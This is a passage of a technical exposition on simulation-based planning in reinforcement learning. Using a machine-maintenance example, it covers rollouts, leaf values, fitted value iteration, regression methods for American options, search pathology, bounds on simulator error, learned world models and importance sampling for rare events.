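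The formula was worse at predicting the effect of adding intermediate rewards to a puzzle. Its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for another algorithm, DQN, while an older bound reached 0.70 for DQN. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a full table of the problem, so it is more useful for explaining past results than for deciding how to approach a new problem.

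Deterministic problems lack the chance events that make simulation necessary. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added them in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* by making each action repeat the previous one with probability 0.25. In more than half of the problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best return, and in many others it was enough to run a few steps of value iteration first. Their algorithm estimates values by fitting a neural network to random rollouts instead of averaging at each state, because a planner may never see the same state twice. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the problems that both had solved, and solved none that both had failed.

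The effective horizon of a random problem is defined as the minimum over k of k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action after k − 1 steps of value iteration, with total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the machine, this expression equals 17.3 at k = 1, 12.3 at k = 2 and 14.1 at k = 3, so the effective horizon is about 12. An exact calculation needs only three steps, and the difference is due to sampling noise.

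In some problems, the values of a random policy are guaranteed to put the moves in the right order. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) shows that in a corridor with a single goal, the value of random walking never falls as the walker gets closer to the goal. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for deterministic trees where the only reward comes at the end and is all or nothing. The random policy's value is then proportional to its chance of success, which is above zero exactly when success is still possible, so a planner that always takes the highest-valued move never enters a branch where success is impossible.

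The theorem needs exact values, but rollouts return almost nothing but zeros in the hidden-leaf problem, even though that problem satisfies all the theorem's conditions. He et al. apply the idea to training language models on mathematics problems, where each word fragment is an action. They start from a trained model and learn the values instead of estimating them by rollouts. They report that their method solved 8.2 percentage points more competition problems at the first attempt than existing methods. This supports their training method but does not show that random rollouts could find a proof.

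### Moves that the base policy cannot exploit

Rollouts undervalue a move whose benefit depends on playing well afterwards. Suppose the base policy services the machine at every step and repairs it if it breaks. For a worn machine, running first scores 9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−30) = 3.6. Servicing first scores 0, because the base policy never runs the good machine that servicing produces.

Even with perfect estimates, the planner therefore runs worn machines, following the same policy as the careless owner. The value of a good machine still improves, as the theorem guarantees, from 0 to 63.01. But running a worn machine is always the wrong choice, and more rollouts only make the planner more likely to choose it.

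In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) describe a mountain race in which a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both trails fork later. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish, worth 1, and the other ends in a chasm, worth 0. Both forest branches lead to a slow finish, worth 3/4. A runner who chooses at random at the fork gets 1/2 on average from the ridge, so the forest scores higher in rollouts, even though a runner who reads the map at the fork gets 1 from the ridge. The all-or-nothing theorem does not apply because the slow finish has an intermediate value.

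They also measured the mismatch between a policy's choices and its later behaviour in 140 small random problems. The mismatch had a correlation of 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon, so the two are only partly related.

For the owner who only services, looking one step further is enough to make servicing the better choice. With a worn machine, servicing and then running scores 9, while running and then choosing the best second move scores 6.19. Bertsekas and Castanon suggest using several base policies and valuing each next state by the policy that does best from there. If the planner adds "always run" as a second base policy, servicing scores 56.71 and running scores 49.32.

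The planner can also repeat the improvement. Starting from the policy of only servicing, one round gives the careless owner's policy and a second gives the best policy. With simulation alone, a second round takes far more computation, because every choice inside a rollout needs rollouts of its own. If one decision takes 3,740 simulator calls with one round, it takes about 14 million with two. Li and colleagues avoid the nesting by training a fast policy on each improved plan, but they guarantee improvement only from the fixed starting state. In the mountain race, a runner whose first plan goes through the forest never reaches the fork on the ridge, so a policy trained on that plan may never learn which branch to take there.

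## Using an approximate value where the simulation stops

The planners described so far either counted no reward after the last simulated step or followed a base policy until discounting made the remaining reward negligible. A planner can also stop early and add an estimate of all the reward that would have followed, called a leaf value. The more accurate the leaf value, the earlier the simulation can stop.

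### How much of a leaf error reaches the root

Suppose every leaf value is within e of the true V*. As in the proof for sparse sampling, averages and maxima cannot increase the largest error, and each step towards the root multiplies it by γ, so after H steps it is at most γ^H e. By the argument in the first section, a planner that chooses actions this way at every step loses at most 2γ^H e/(1 − γ) in the long run.

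Halving the error in the leaf value halves that bound, which saves 6.6 steps of look-ahead at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

For example, suppose the machine's owner guesses that a good machine is worth 80, a worn one 50 and a broken one 40. The true values are 78.74, 70.87 and 40.87, so e is 20.87, all of it from undervaluing worn machines. Exact calculation for a worn machine, with these guesses at the leaves, gives:

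| Steps ahead | Run now | Service now | Larger of the two errors | Bound γ^H e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.20 | 72.00 | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 68.40 | 66.51 | 4.4 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 64.82 | 68.40 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 65.16 | 68.71 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| no limit | 67.38 | 70.87 | 0 | 0 |

With zeros at the leaves, the three-step estimates were off by as much as 54.9. Using the rough guesses instead cut the largest error to 2.6. But at two steps the owner chooses wrongly, even though both estimates are closer to the truth than the worse of the two one-step estimates. The last part of this section returns to this wrong choice.

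Putting 60 instead of 0 at every leaf gives the owner much more accurate value estimates, but it doesn't change the choice at any depth, because it adds γ^H × 60 to the estimates for both actions.

### Short rollouts and long ones

Leaf values also make shorter rollouts possible. A *truncated rollout* follows the base policy for a few steps and then adds the discounted leaf value of the state it reaches. The total of a short rollout varies little because it includes few random events, but it depends heavily on the leaf value. In a long rollout, discounting shrinks the leaf value almost to zero, but the total varies more because it includes more random events.

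In this example, the leaf values are exact for the careless owner's policy of always running the machine, except that they overvalue a worn machine by 10. The true gap in favour of servicing a worn machine first is 7.40. The last two columns show what a planner needs to choose correctly 98% of the time.

| Steps simulated | Average estimated gap | Standard deviation of the difference, one rollout each | Rollouts per action | Simulator calls |
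| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 11.7 | about 14,000 | about 28,000 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 14.4 | 39 | 156 |
| 3 | 6.51 | 16.0 | 25 | 150 |
| 4 | 7.13 | 17.4 | 24 | 192 |
| 55 | 7.40 | 21.4 | 34 | 3,740 |

Stopping after three steps needs a twenty-fifth as much simulation as full rollouts, even when the leaf value is badly wrong for one state in three. Stopping after one step is far too early, because running the machine usually leaves it worn, and the estimate then includes most of the leaf value's error.

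Tesauro and Galperin used truncated rollouts in backgammon for networks that were too slow to play games to the end. They stopped each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and recorded the network's estimate of the position. Truncated rollouts were at least ten times faster than full rollouts and still made far fewer errors than the network alone.

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo averaged a network's estimate of each leaf's value with the result of a fast rollout. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the network's estimate alone and were stronger, which shows that a good leaf value can replace playing to the end. They learned to estimate that value from millions of games with an exact simulator. Dropping the rollouts may not be why they were stronger, because they also had better networks and training.

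### Fitting a value function to sampled states

A planner without a ready-made leaf value can build one by *fitted value iteration*, which is value iteration on a sample of states. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, analyse this version:

1. Choose a family of functions, such as polynomials or neural networks, and a starting function V₀ from it.
2. Draw N states at random from a chosen training distribution.
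3. For each of these states and each action, call the simulator M times. Average the reward plus γ times the current function's value at the next state.
4. Take the largest of these averages over the actions as the state's target.
5. Fit the function in the family that comes closest to the N targets. This is the next V.
6. Repeat from step 2, K times in all.

The result gives a value for every state, including states the planner never sampled.

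Their test problem is a product that wears out. Each step adds a random amount of use, 2 on average, and maintenance costs 4 times the total use x. A replacement costs 30, and γ is 0.6. The best policy replaces the product once x passes 4.87. If V starts at 0, the first targets are −4x up to x = 7.5 and −30 beyond. No polynomial has a corner like the one at x = 7.5, so every fit leaves some error. With 100 states, 10 next states per action and 20 rounds, the final error fell as the polynomials' degree rose, then grew again as they began to fit the noise.

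Munos and Szepesvári also compared drawing fresh samples in each round with drawing one larger sample and reusing it in all ten rounds. With the same total number of draws, reuse gave much less scatter and hardly more bias. The maximum in step 4 is biased upward unless M is large, and controlling this bias requires extra samples. Under their bound for least-squares fitting, halving the sampling error takes about 64 times as many draws, compared with 16 times for ordinary regression analysed by similar methods.

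### How fitting errors build up

If every fit is within δ of its target function at every state, the errors from successive rounds add up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Choosing actions by the final function then loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². This bound is 7.5δ at γ = 0.6, 180δ at 0.9 and 19,800δ at 0.99.

But δ need not stay small, even if the family contains the exact answer. A well-known example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The family consists of functions with value w in the first state and 2w in the second, so w = 0 gives the true values. The target for both states is 2γw, and the least-squares fit is w′ = 1.2γw. At γ = 0.9, this is 1.08w, so a nonzero estimate grows by 8% per round and is about 47 times its starting value after fifty rounds.

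The relevant measure is therefore how well the family can fit the *updated* version of any of its own members. Munos and Szepesvári call the largest error in this fit the *inherent Bellman error*. In the example it is infinite, because the error grows without limit as w increases.

The weights on the training states matter too. In the long run, any policy in this example stays in the second state. If nine-tenths of the weight is on that state instead of half, the fit becomes w′ = 0.92w, and the estimate shrinks to zero with repeated fitting.

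In the general bound, a coefficient C measures this coverage. It compares the probability of reaching a state, under any sequence of policies, with the probability of drawing that state for training. For least-squares fitting, the average loss is at most

(2γ/(1 − γ)²) × √C × d

plus terms that vanish with more samples and rounds, where d is the inherent Bellman error, averaged over the training distribution. In the replacement problem, C is at most 5. If instead the machine's owner trains on states of which only one in ten thousand is a broken machine, while running a worn machine breaks it one time in five, the ratio for that state alone is 2,000, and √C could be as high as 45. The coefficient has to allow for every policy because nobody knows in advance which one the method will produce. Rawat warns that approximate methods like these can settle on a poor policy without any sign of trouble.

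### Regression for options

Coverage is easier to get for an American option because the holder's decisions do not move the share price, so paths simulated from today's price visit the right states whatever the exercise rule. Munos and Szepesvári note that, for this kind of problem, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved an error bound that depends only on how well the family can represent the optimal value.

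The best-known method comes from *Valuing American Options by Simulation* (Longstaff and Schwartz, 2001), which illustrates it with eight simulated paths. The option is a right to sell a share for 1.10 on any of three dates. The share starts at 1.00, and a payment made one date later is worth 0.942 as much. The method works backwards from the last date. Exercising at date 2 pays something on only five paths. For those paths, the method regresses the discounted payoff at date 3 on the date-2 price and its square, and the fitted curve estimates the expected value of waiting.

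| Path | Price at date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Exercising at date 2 pays | Fitted value of waiting | Decision at date 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.037 | wait |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.54 | nothing | not fitted | wait |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.046 | wait |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.118 | exercise |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 1.52 | nothing | not fitted | wait |
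| 6 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.152 | exercise |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.157 | exercise |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.34 | nothing | not fitted | wait |

On path 4, waiting would have paid 0.18 at date 3, which is worth 0.17 at date 2. The holder cannot know that at date 2, so the method exercises for 0.13. Running the same regression at date 1, using the money each path would collect later, leads the method to exercise on paths 4, 6, 7 and 8. The average discounted payoff is 0.114, about twice the 0.056 from always waiting until date 3.

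The fitted values are used only to decide whether to stop. The average uses each path's actual payoff, so a poor fit does harm only when it changes a decision. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's method instead carries the fitted values back to the previous date, as fitted value iteration does, so their errors enter the next regression. Stentoft, in *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation*, compares the two approaches and traces the use of regression with simulation back to at least 1996.

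García (2001), in *Convergence and Biases of Monte Carlo Estimates of American Option Prices*, finds the same two biases as in the random trees of Broadie and Glasserman. The estimated price tends to be too high if the same paths set the exercise rule and value it, and too low if fresh paths value it. The upward bias is certain only if the family of rules contains the best one, because leaving out the best rule lowers the price. García puts the upward bias at up to 5% of the option's value for the sample sizes in earlier studies. It could be much larger with eight paths, five of them used in a regression with three coefficients.

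### When the right features are not enough

Linear functions are perhaps the simplest family. Each state-action pair has a list of d known numbers, its *features*, and the action value is a weighted sum of them. Any finite problem fits this form with one feature per state-action pair, but then d is 5 for one machine and billions for twenty. The hope is that a small d will be enough. If Q* is exactly linear, only d weights are unknown, so a planner with a simulator might seem to need little more than d good measurements.

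That is nearly right for a single decision, but Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that it is false for longer problems. For some problems, the number of simulator calls needed grows exponentially in d or in the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number. With discounting and no fixed end, it grows exponentially in d.

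The example has a very large set of actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, and one of them, unknown to the planner, is the best in every state. The planner can identify it only by trying it or by receiving a rare reward at the last step. The number of actions grows exponentially with d, so trying them all takes too long. The probability of the last reward shrinks exponentially with H, and in a 50-step problem it is at most one in 1.9 billion. The action gap is just as small at the end, but it grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, so choosing the right action there matters a great deal.

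The natural algorithm works backwards, fitting the weights at each step by least squares. In the worst case, its error grows by a factor of 2 + √(2d) per step, where d is the number of features. With eight features, that is a factor of 6 per step, or about 60 million over ten steps.

Several added conditions make efficient planning or learning possible again:

| What is linear | Added condition | Result |
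| --- | --- | --- |
| Q* | rewards and transitions involve no chance | at most d wrong choices over any number of episodes |
| Q* | a minimum action gap, and a simulator that can return to visited states | efficient planning |
| Q* | every feature vector is a weighted average of a small set of them | efficient planning |
| action values of every policy | a simulator | efficient planning |
| action values of every policy | transitions involve no chance, but no simulator | efficient learning |

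Earlier methods returned to the same state in the simulator to collect new data each time the policy changed. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids this by fixing the policy in states that the data already cover well and using only the part of each episode that follows this fixed policy, so the old data stay valid. Starting states and rewards may still be random. With d features, H steps and T episodes, the total loss is of order dH³√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten features and ten steps, bringing the average loss per episode down to 1 takes on the order of 10^8 episodes.

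Requiring linear values for every policy is a strong condition, but relaxing it soon makes the problem hard again. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assume linear values only for a chosen set of policies. Finding a policy nearly as good as the best in that set is NP-hard, even with a simulator, if the set contains the policies that are greedy with respect to some weighted sum of a second list of features. Weisz and colleagues report that if the values of all policies are linear to within ε, a planner can efficiently reach a loss of order √d × ε, but reaching order ε can again take exponentially many simulator calls.

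These are worst cases, so a given network may still provide a good leaf value. But they rule out a general guarantee based only on the features being able to represent Q*.

### When a deeper search chooses worse

A deeper search shrinks the bound γ^H e but doesn't always give a better choice, because the bound limits only the largest error, while the choice depends on how the errors differ between the competing actions. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that for an infinite class of two-player games, searching deeper makes the decision more and more random, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game.

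In the simplest of these games, each player has two moves at every turn, and every position is a forced win for one side. A player in a winning position always has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it, and a player in a losing position has only losing moves. Suppose a program judges each position at the edge of its search correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and works back by minimax. If it breaks ties at random, the probability that it finds the winning move is:

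| Search depth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the right move | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 59% | 53% |

This happens because repeated maxima and minima over independent errors mostly erase the difference between the two moves. At depth 10, the program rates the winning move as a win only 27% of the time, and the losing move 20% of the time. Usually both moves get the same value and the program has to choose at random. No discounting shrinks the errors as values are passed up the tree.

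Nau noted that chess and checkers do not seem to show this pathology. One likely reason is that neighbouring positions in these games tend to be similar in strength, so the estimates at the edge of the search support one another. In *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology*, Nau (1983) showed that the structure of the game matters, since changing the games in one class removed the pathology.

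The effect also occurs without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* studies it in programs that find paths on maps from commercial computer games. In the worn-machine example above, looking one step ahead gave the right choice and looking two steps ahead gave the wrong one, because the leaf values were too low for worn machines. With one step, only running the machine can leave it worn, so the error lowers the estimate for running, which happens to be the worse action. With two steps, an owner who runs the machine now can service it next and end with a good machine, while an owner who services it now runs it next and ends with a worn one three times in ten. The error now lowers the estimate for servicing, so running looks better. From three steps on, the error is small enough, and similar enough for both actions, that the choice is right again.

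Sampling noise can also make a deeper search worse, as it did in the three-step tree with zeros at the leaves. This can happen even with exact leaf values, which leave no error for a deeper search to reduce. With ten draws per action, looking ahead two steps instead of one takes about twenty times as many simulator calls and raises the probability of wrongly running the worn machine from 10.7% to 11.7%.

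## When the simulator is wrong or misses rare events

More samples only bring an estimate closer to the value under the simulator, which may be wrong. If the owner's simulator uses a breakdown probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2, the owner will always run the machine. From the worn state, the owner will expect 75.75 but get 49.32, while servicing would earn 70.87.

Ten thousand rollouts in this simulator estimate the value of running with a standard error of 0.14. The real value is 26.4 lower than the estimate, a gap of almost 200 standard errors. The samples alone can't reveal this error, because every rollout uses the same wrong probability. Finding it requires a comparison with real outcomes, which the next section covers.

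| Breakdown probability in the simulator | Value of a worn machine in the simulator | Choice | Value the owner really gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 86.81 | run | 49.32 |
| 0.05 | 75.75 | run | 49.32 |
| 0.07 | 71.06 | run | 49.32 |
| 0.10 | 70.87 | service | 70.87 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 70.87 | service | 70.87 |

The owner's choice changes when the simulator's probability crosses 0.071. Simulators that use 0.01 and 0.07 both lead to the wrong choice, so the owner loses the same amount with either, even though 0.07 is closer to the truth. A simulator that uses 0.10 is still off by half, but it leads to the right choice, so the owner loses nothing.

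### How an error per step adds up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds the error in a policy's value when the simulator's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest share of probability that would have to move, in any state, to turn the simulator's distribution of next states into the real one. For the simulator with 0.05, ε is 0.15.

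Let V and V̂ be the values of the same policy in the real problem and in the simulator, and let P and P̂ be the two sets of transition probabilities. Let z be the state where V and V̂ differ most, D the size of that difference, and b the policy's action at z. If the rewards are correct, they cancel, and

V(z) − V̂(z) = γ Σ (P(s′ | z, b) − P̂(s′ | z, b)) V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | z, b) (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).

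Moving a share ε of the probability between states whose simulated values differ by at most W changes the average by at most εW. The last sum is at most D. So D ≤ γεW + γD, and therefore D ≤ γεW/(1 − γ). If rewards lie in a range of width R, then W is at most R/(1 − γ), which gives the usual form of the lemma:

D ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)².

The bound on the error from wrong transitions has two factors of 1/(1 − γ), one because a single wrong transition can change all the later reward, and the other because the simulator can make the mistake again at every step. Errors of up to ε_R in the rewards add at most ε_R/(1 − γ) to the total error.

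At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an ε of only 0.01 gives a bound of 99, when no value can be above 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this looseness to the recursion, which lets the real and simulated futures drift apart by another ε at every step without limit. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions of states have in common. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t is left. With correct rewards, the bound becomes

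D ≤ R × (1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))),

which is 49.7 in this example. A simple case reaches it. A machine really pays 1 at every step for ever, but in the simulator it has a 1% chance per step of stopping for good. The real value is 100 and the simulated one is 50.3, as if the simulator had used a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from training simulators differently, since better analysis cannot provide them.

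Knowing more about the problem does tighten the bound. For the owner who always runs the machine:

| What the calculation uses | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- |
| rewards between −30 and 10 (simulation lemma) | 540 |
| the same, with overlap (Lobel and Parr) | 230 |
| the spread of state values in the simulator, 38.2 | 51.6 |
| the states that the policy really visits | 26.4 |

The last row comes from a sharper form of the lemma. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses this form. An error counts only in states that the policy reaches in the real problem, and only as far as it changes the expected value of the next state. Each time the owner runs a worn machine, the simulator overstates that expected value by 0.9 × 0.15 × 31.7 = 4.28. This happens about 6.2 times, in discounted terms, which gives the whole error of 26.4. The wrong probability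 does not affect the value of always servicing a worn machine, because that policy never runs one.

Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from acting on the simulator's best policy is at most twice the largest value error. The loss has three parts. For the worn machine, the simulator values the servicing policy correctly (an error of 0), values running 4.88 higher than servicing, and overvalues running by 26.43, so the loss is 0 − 4.88 + 26.43 = 21.55. The second part can never add to the loss, because the planner picks the policy with the highest simulated value.

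Any estimate of the breakdown probability above 0.071 leads the owner to the right choice, but a guarantee based only on the spread of the true state values would require an estimate within 0.005 of the true probability.

### Simulators fitted to data

Engineers often get a simulator's transition probabilities by writing down the physics and fitting a few constants to measurements. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at this for a two-legged robot on a slippery floor. The friction coefficient in the test environment was 0.25, but fitting it to recorded motion gave 0.89. A walking policy optimised for the fitted value completed none of its test segments.

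The alternative is to fit the whole transition rule, usually with a neural network that predicts the next state from recent states and actions. Such a learned simulator, or *world model*, can represent effects that the engineer left out. But to simulate many steps, it has to take its own predictions as input. If each prediction is off by e, and the system multiplies any existing deviation by L per step, the deviation after H steps can reach

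e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

For L = 1.1 this is 16e after 10 steps and about 1,160e after 50. For L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10e, because the system damps old errors. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models and found that error grew exponentially in one and much more slowly in the other three. On a task with a spinning object, the error shrank over time, probably because the object came to rest.

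How a model is trained also affects its long-run accuracy. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared two ways of training the same kind of model for a robot. One trains the model to predict the next step from real data, and the other trains it to predict several steps in a row from its own predictions. After 368 simulated steps, the model trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of the other, and it did worse in all ten test episodes. On a held-out pair of episodes, it was less accurate than always predicting the average state. But it was slightly more accurate at one step ahead on short test windows, so someone choosing by a one-step test would have picked the wrong model.

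### Short simulations from real states

A planner can avoid long chains of predictions by starting each rollout from a state the real system has visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a learning method called MBPO. MBPO records real steps, fits a group of neural networks to them, simulates k steps of the current policy from randomly chosen recorded states, and improves the policy on the simulated steps.

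The recorded states come from an older policy, which is a cost of its own. Suppose the policy's action probabilities have shifted by at most ε_π since then, in the same measure as before, and the model's error per step is at most ε_m. The real return then falls short of the simulated return by at most

2R × (γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m/(1 − γ)),

where R is now the largest reward. Longer rollouts shrink the cost of outdated starting states and increase the cost of model error. At γ = 0.9, with ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is seven steps. If the model's error is as large as the policy's shift, simulating gains nothing.

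That calculation uses the model's error under the new policy, which the planner can only estimate. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst case for this error, the best k was always zero. They therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

MBPO did as well after 300,000 environment steps on a simulated four-legged robot as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, single-step model rollouts kept much of the benefit, and the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps still looked accurate but produced worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

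Later work finds the same trade-off, at different lengths. Dai and colleagues improved their robot's policy inside a learned simulator and then ran it 500 times per setting in a physics simulator:

| Steps per simulated rollout | Success with a heavy load | Success on a slippery floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,000 | 71.4% | 12.6% |

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a method for automated driving, performed best with five-step rollouts, and longer ones made its value estimates too high. Other methods have worked with longer rollouts. *WIMLE* (2026), whose model accounts for its own uncertainty, remained stable at 40 steps on a hurdles task, and *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports steady gains from longer rollouts over the range it tested. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning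 Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made long rollouts workable by using a hundred networks instead of MBPO's handful and changing their internal scaling. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), such remedies help but none removes the problem.

Optimising a policy inside a learned simulator also tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes, which is the optimizer's curse with model error in place of sampling noise. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, a model fitted to data from a single policy predicted steady walking for a candidate policy that actually collapsed at once. More varied data helped. With 40,000 recorded steps in every case, the final policy scored 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320. A penalty for entering states where the fitted networks disagreed raised success on the slippery floor from 77.6% to 93.6%,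 but a penalty ten times as strong cut it to 60.4%.

In trials on the physical robot, the original policy failed every time, while the adapted one succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil.

### Events outside the data

Weather forecasting is the largest test of how learned simulators handle events that barely appear in their training data. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They found that learned models often match or beat physics-based ones on the kinds of extremes included in their training data. Physics-based models were generally better on record-breaking events, where learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size. In one exception, two learned models forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was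 about twice the regional maximum in their training data, perhaps because that data included similar storms elsewhere.

Nearly all of those record tests used models that return a single forecast, and the review left out preprints. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned models that return a range of possible outcomes. Over land in 2022, they beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage on wind records faded for longer forecasts and larger margins. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) likewise found that such models missed far fewer heat records.

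Part of the earlier result may come from how researchers chose the cases. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 35 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the forecast gives that mean. About 7% of such days break a record of 38, and their average temperature is 38.9, so a perfect forecast of the mean looks 3.9 degrees too low on those days.

A simulator that gives only one forecast per step is seriously flawed for planning, even if that forecast is the best single one. If it always returns the most likely next state, a worn machine never breaks in simulation, and the estimated value of running it forever is 90.

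### Events that the samples miss

Even a correct simulator can give misleading estimates if the event that matters rarely appears in the samples. Suppose skipping a fire inspection saves the owner 2 but carries a 0.01 probability of a fire that costs 1,000. The expected cost of a fire is 10, so skipping loses 8 on average. If the owner simulates 100 skipped inspections, the probability that none has a fire is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Skipping then looks better by 2, with a standard error of zero. The same failure occurs when ten simulated worn machines all survive.

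The owner can't detect a missed rare event from the standard error, but can use the sample size to bound its probability. If an event has probability p, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 100 draws without a fire, the owner can rule out probabilities above about 0.03, but a probability of 0.03 would mean an expected cost of 30. The owner would need about 1,500 draws without a fire to justify skipping the inspection.

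Measuring a rare probability accurately is harder still. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, however rare the event. Arief, Huang and colleagues put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). At that rate, a self-driving car would need 6.7 billion test miles, simulated or real, to produce 100 accidents.

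### Sampling the rare event more often

*Importance sampling* simulates the rare event more often than it really happens and corrects for this by weighting each sample by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. If the owner raises the chance of fire to 0.5, a draw with a fire has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and counts as a cost of 20, and a draw without one counts as zero. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation of a draw falls from 99.5 to 10, so the owner needs about a hundredth as many draws for the same precision.

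*FIRE* (2022) applies this to networks of small servers that keep backup copies of running services. If the simulation samples server failures at their natural rate, the learned policy may skip backups to save storage. The method raises the failure rate during training and corrects the updates for the higher rate.

The weights cannot correct for failures that the new distribution almost never produces. Arief and colleagues prove this with a normally distributed input and two separate failure regions. For example, suppose the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above 3 or below −3, which has probability 0.0027. A planner who knows only about the upper region might draw inputs around 3. Ten thousand weighted draws then give about 0.00135, half the true value, with a measured standard error of 2%. The real standard deviation of a single weighted draw is about 64,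 but it comes almost entirely from inputs below −3, which this planner would draw about once in a billion times.

### Weights over many steps

Importance sampling can also estimate the value of a new policy from records of an old one, without a simulator. It weights each recorded history by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and introduce no model error.

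The drawback is that each history's weight is a product of ratios, one per decision, of the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action to the old policy's. Suppose the previous owner tossed a coin to decide whether to run or service the machine, and the new policy always runs a good machine and services a worn one. The weight doubles each time the coin toss matched the new policy's choice and becomes zero the first time it did not. After 20 decisions, about one history in a million has a weight of about a million, and the rest have a weight of zero.

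*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the mean squared error of an importance sampling estimate can grow as 2^H over H steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilize the estimate, does not prevent this growth. Another variant weights each reward using only the decisions up to that point, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always give a lower variance than using every decision.

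Small differences between policies also compound over many steps. If the old policy chose each of two actions half the time and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the average squared weight after H steps is 1.04^H, which is 50 after 100 steps and 10^17 after 1,000. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a better measure of the samples needed, which is roughly the exponential of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the weight when the new policy generates the histories. In this example, that is about 8 histories for 100 steps and 560 million for 1,000. The variance therefore overstates the number of histories needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

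Structure in the problem can shorten the product. Guo and colleagues show that if both policies choose among the same routines, each at least J steps long, the worst-case growth falls to 2^(H/J). A history can also be split wherever the state has the same distribution under both policies, and the two parts weighted separately. In a taxi problem, it can be split at the moment the passenger gets in.

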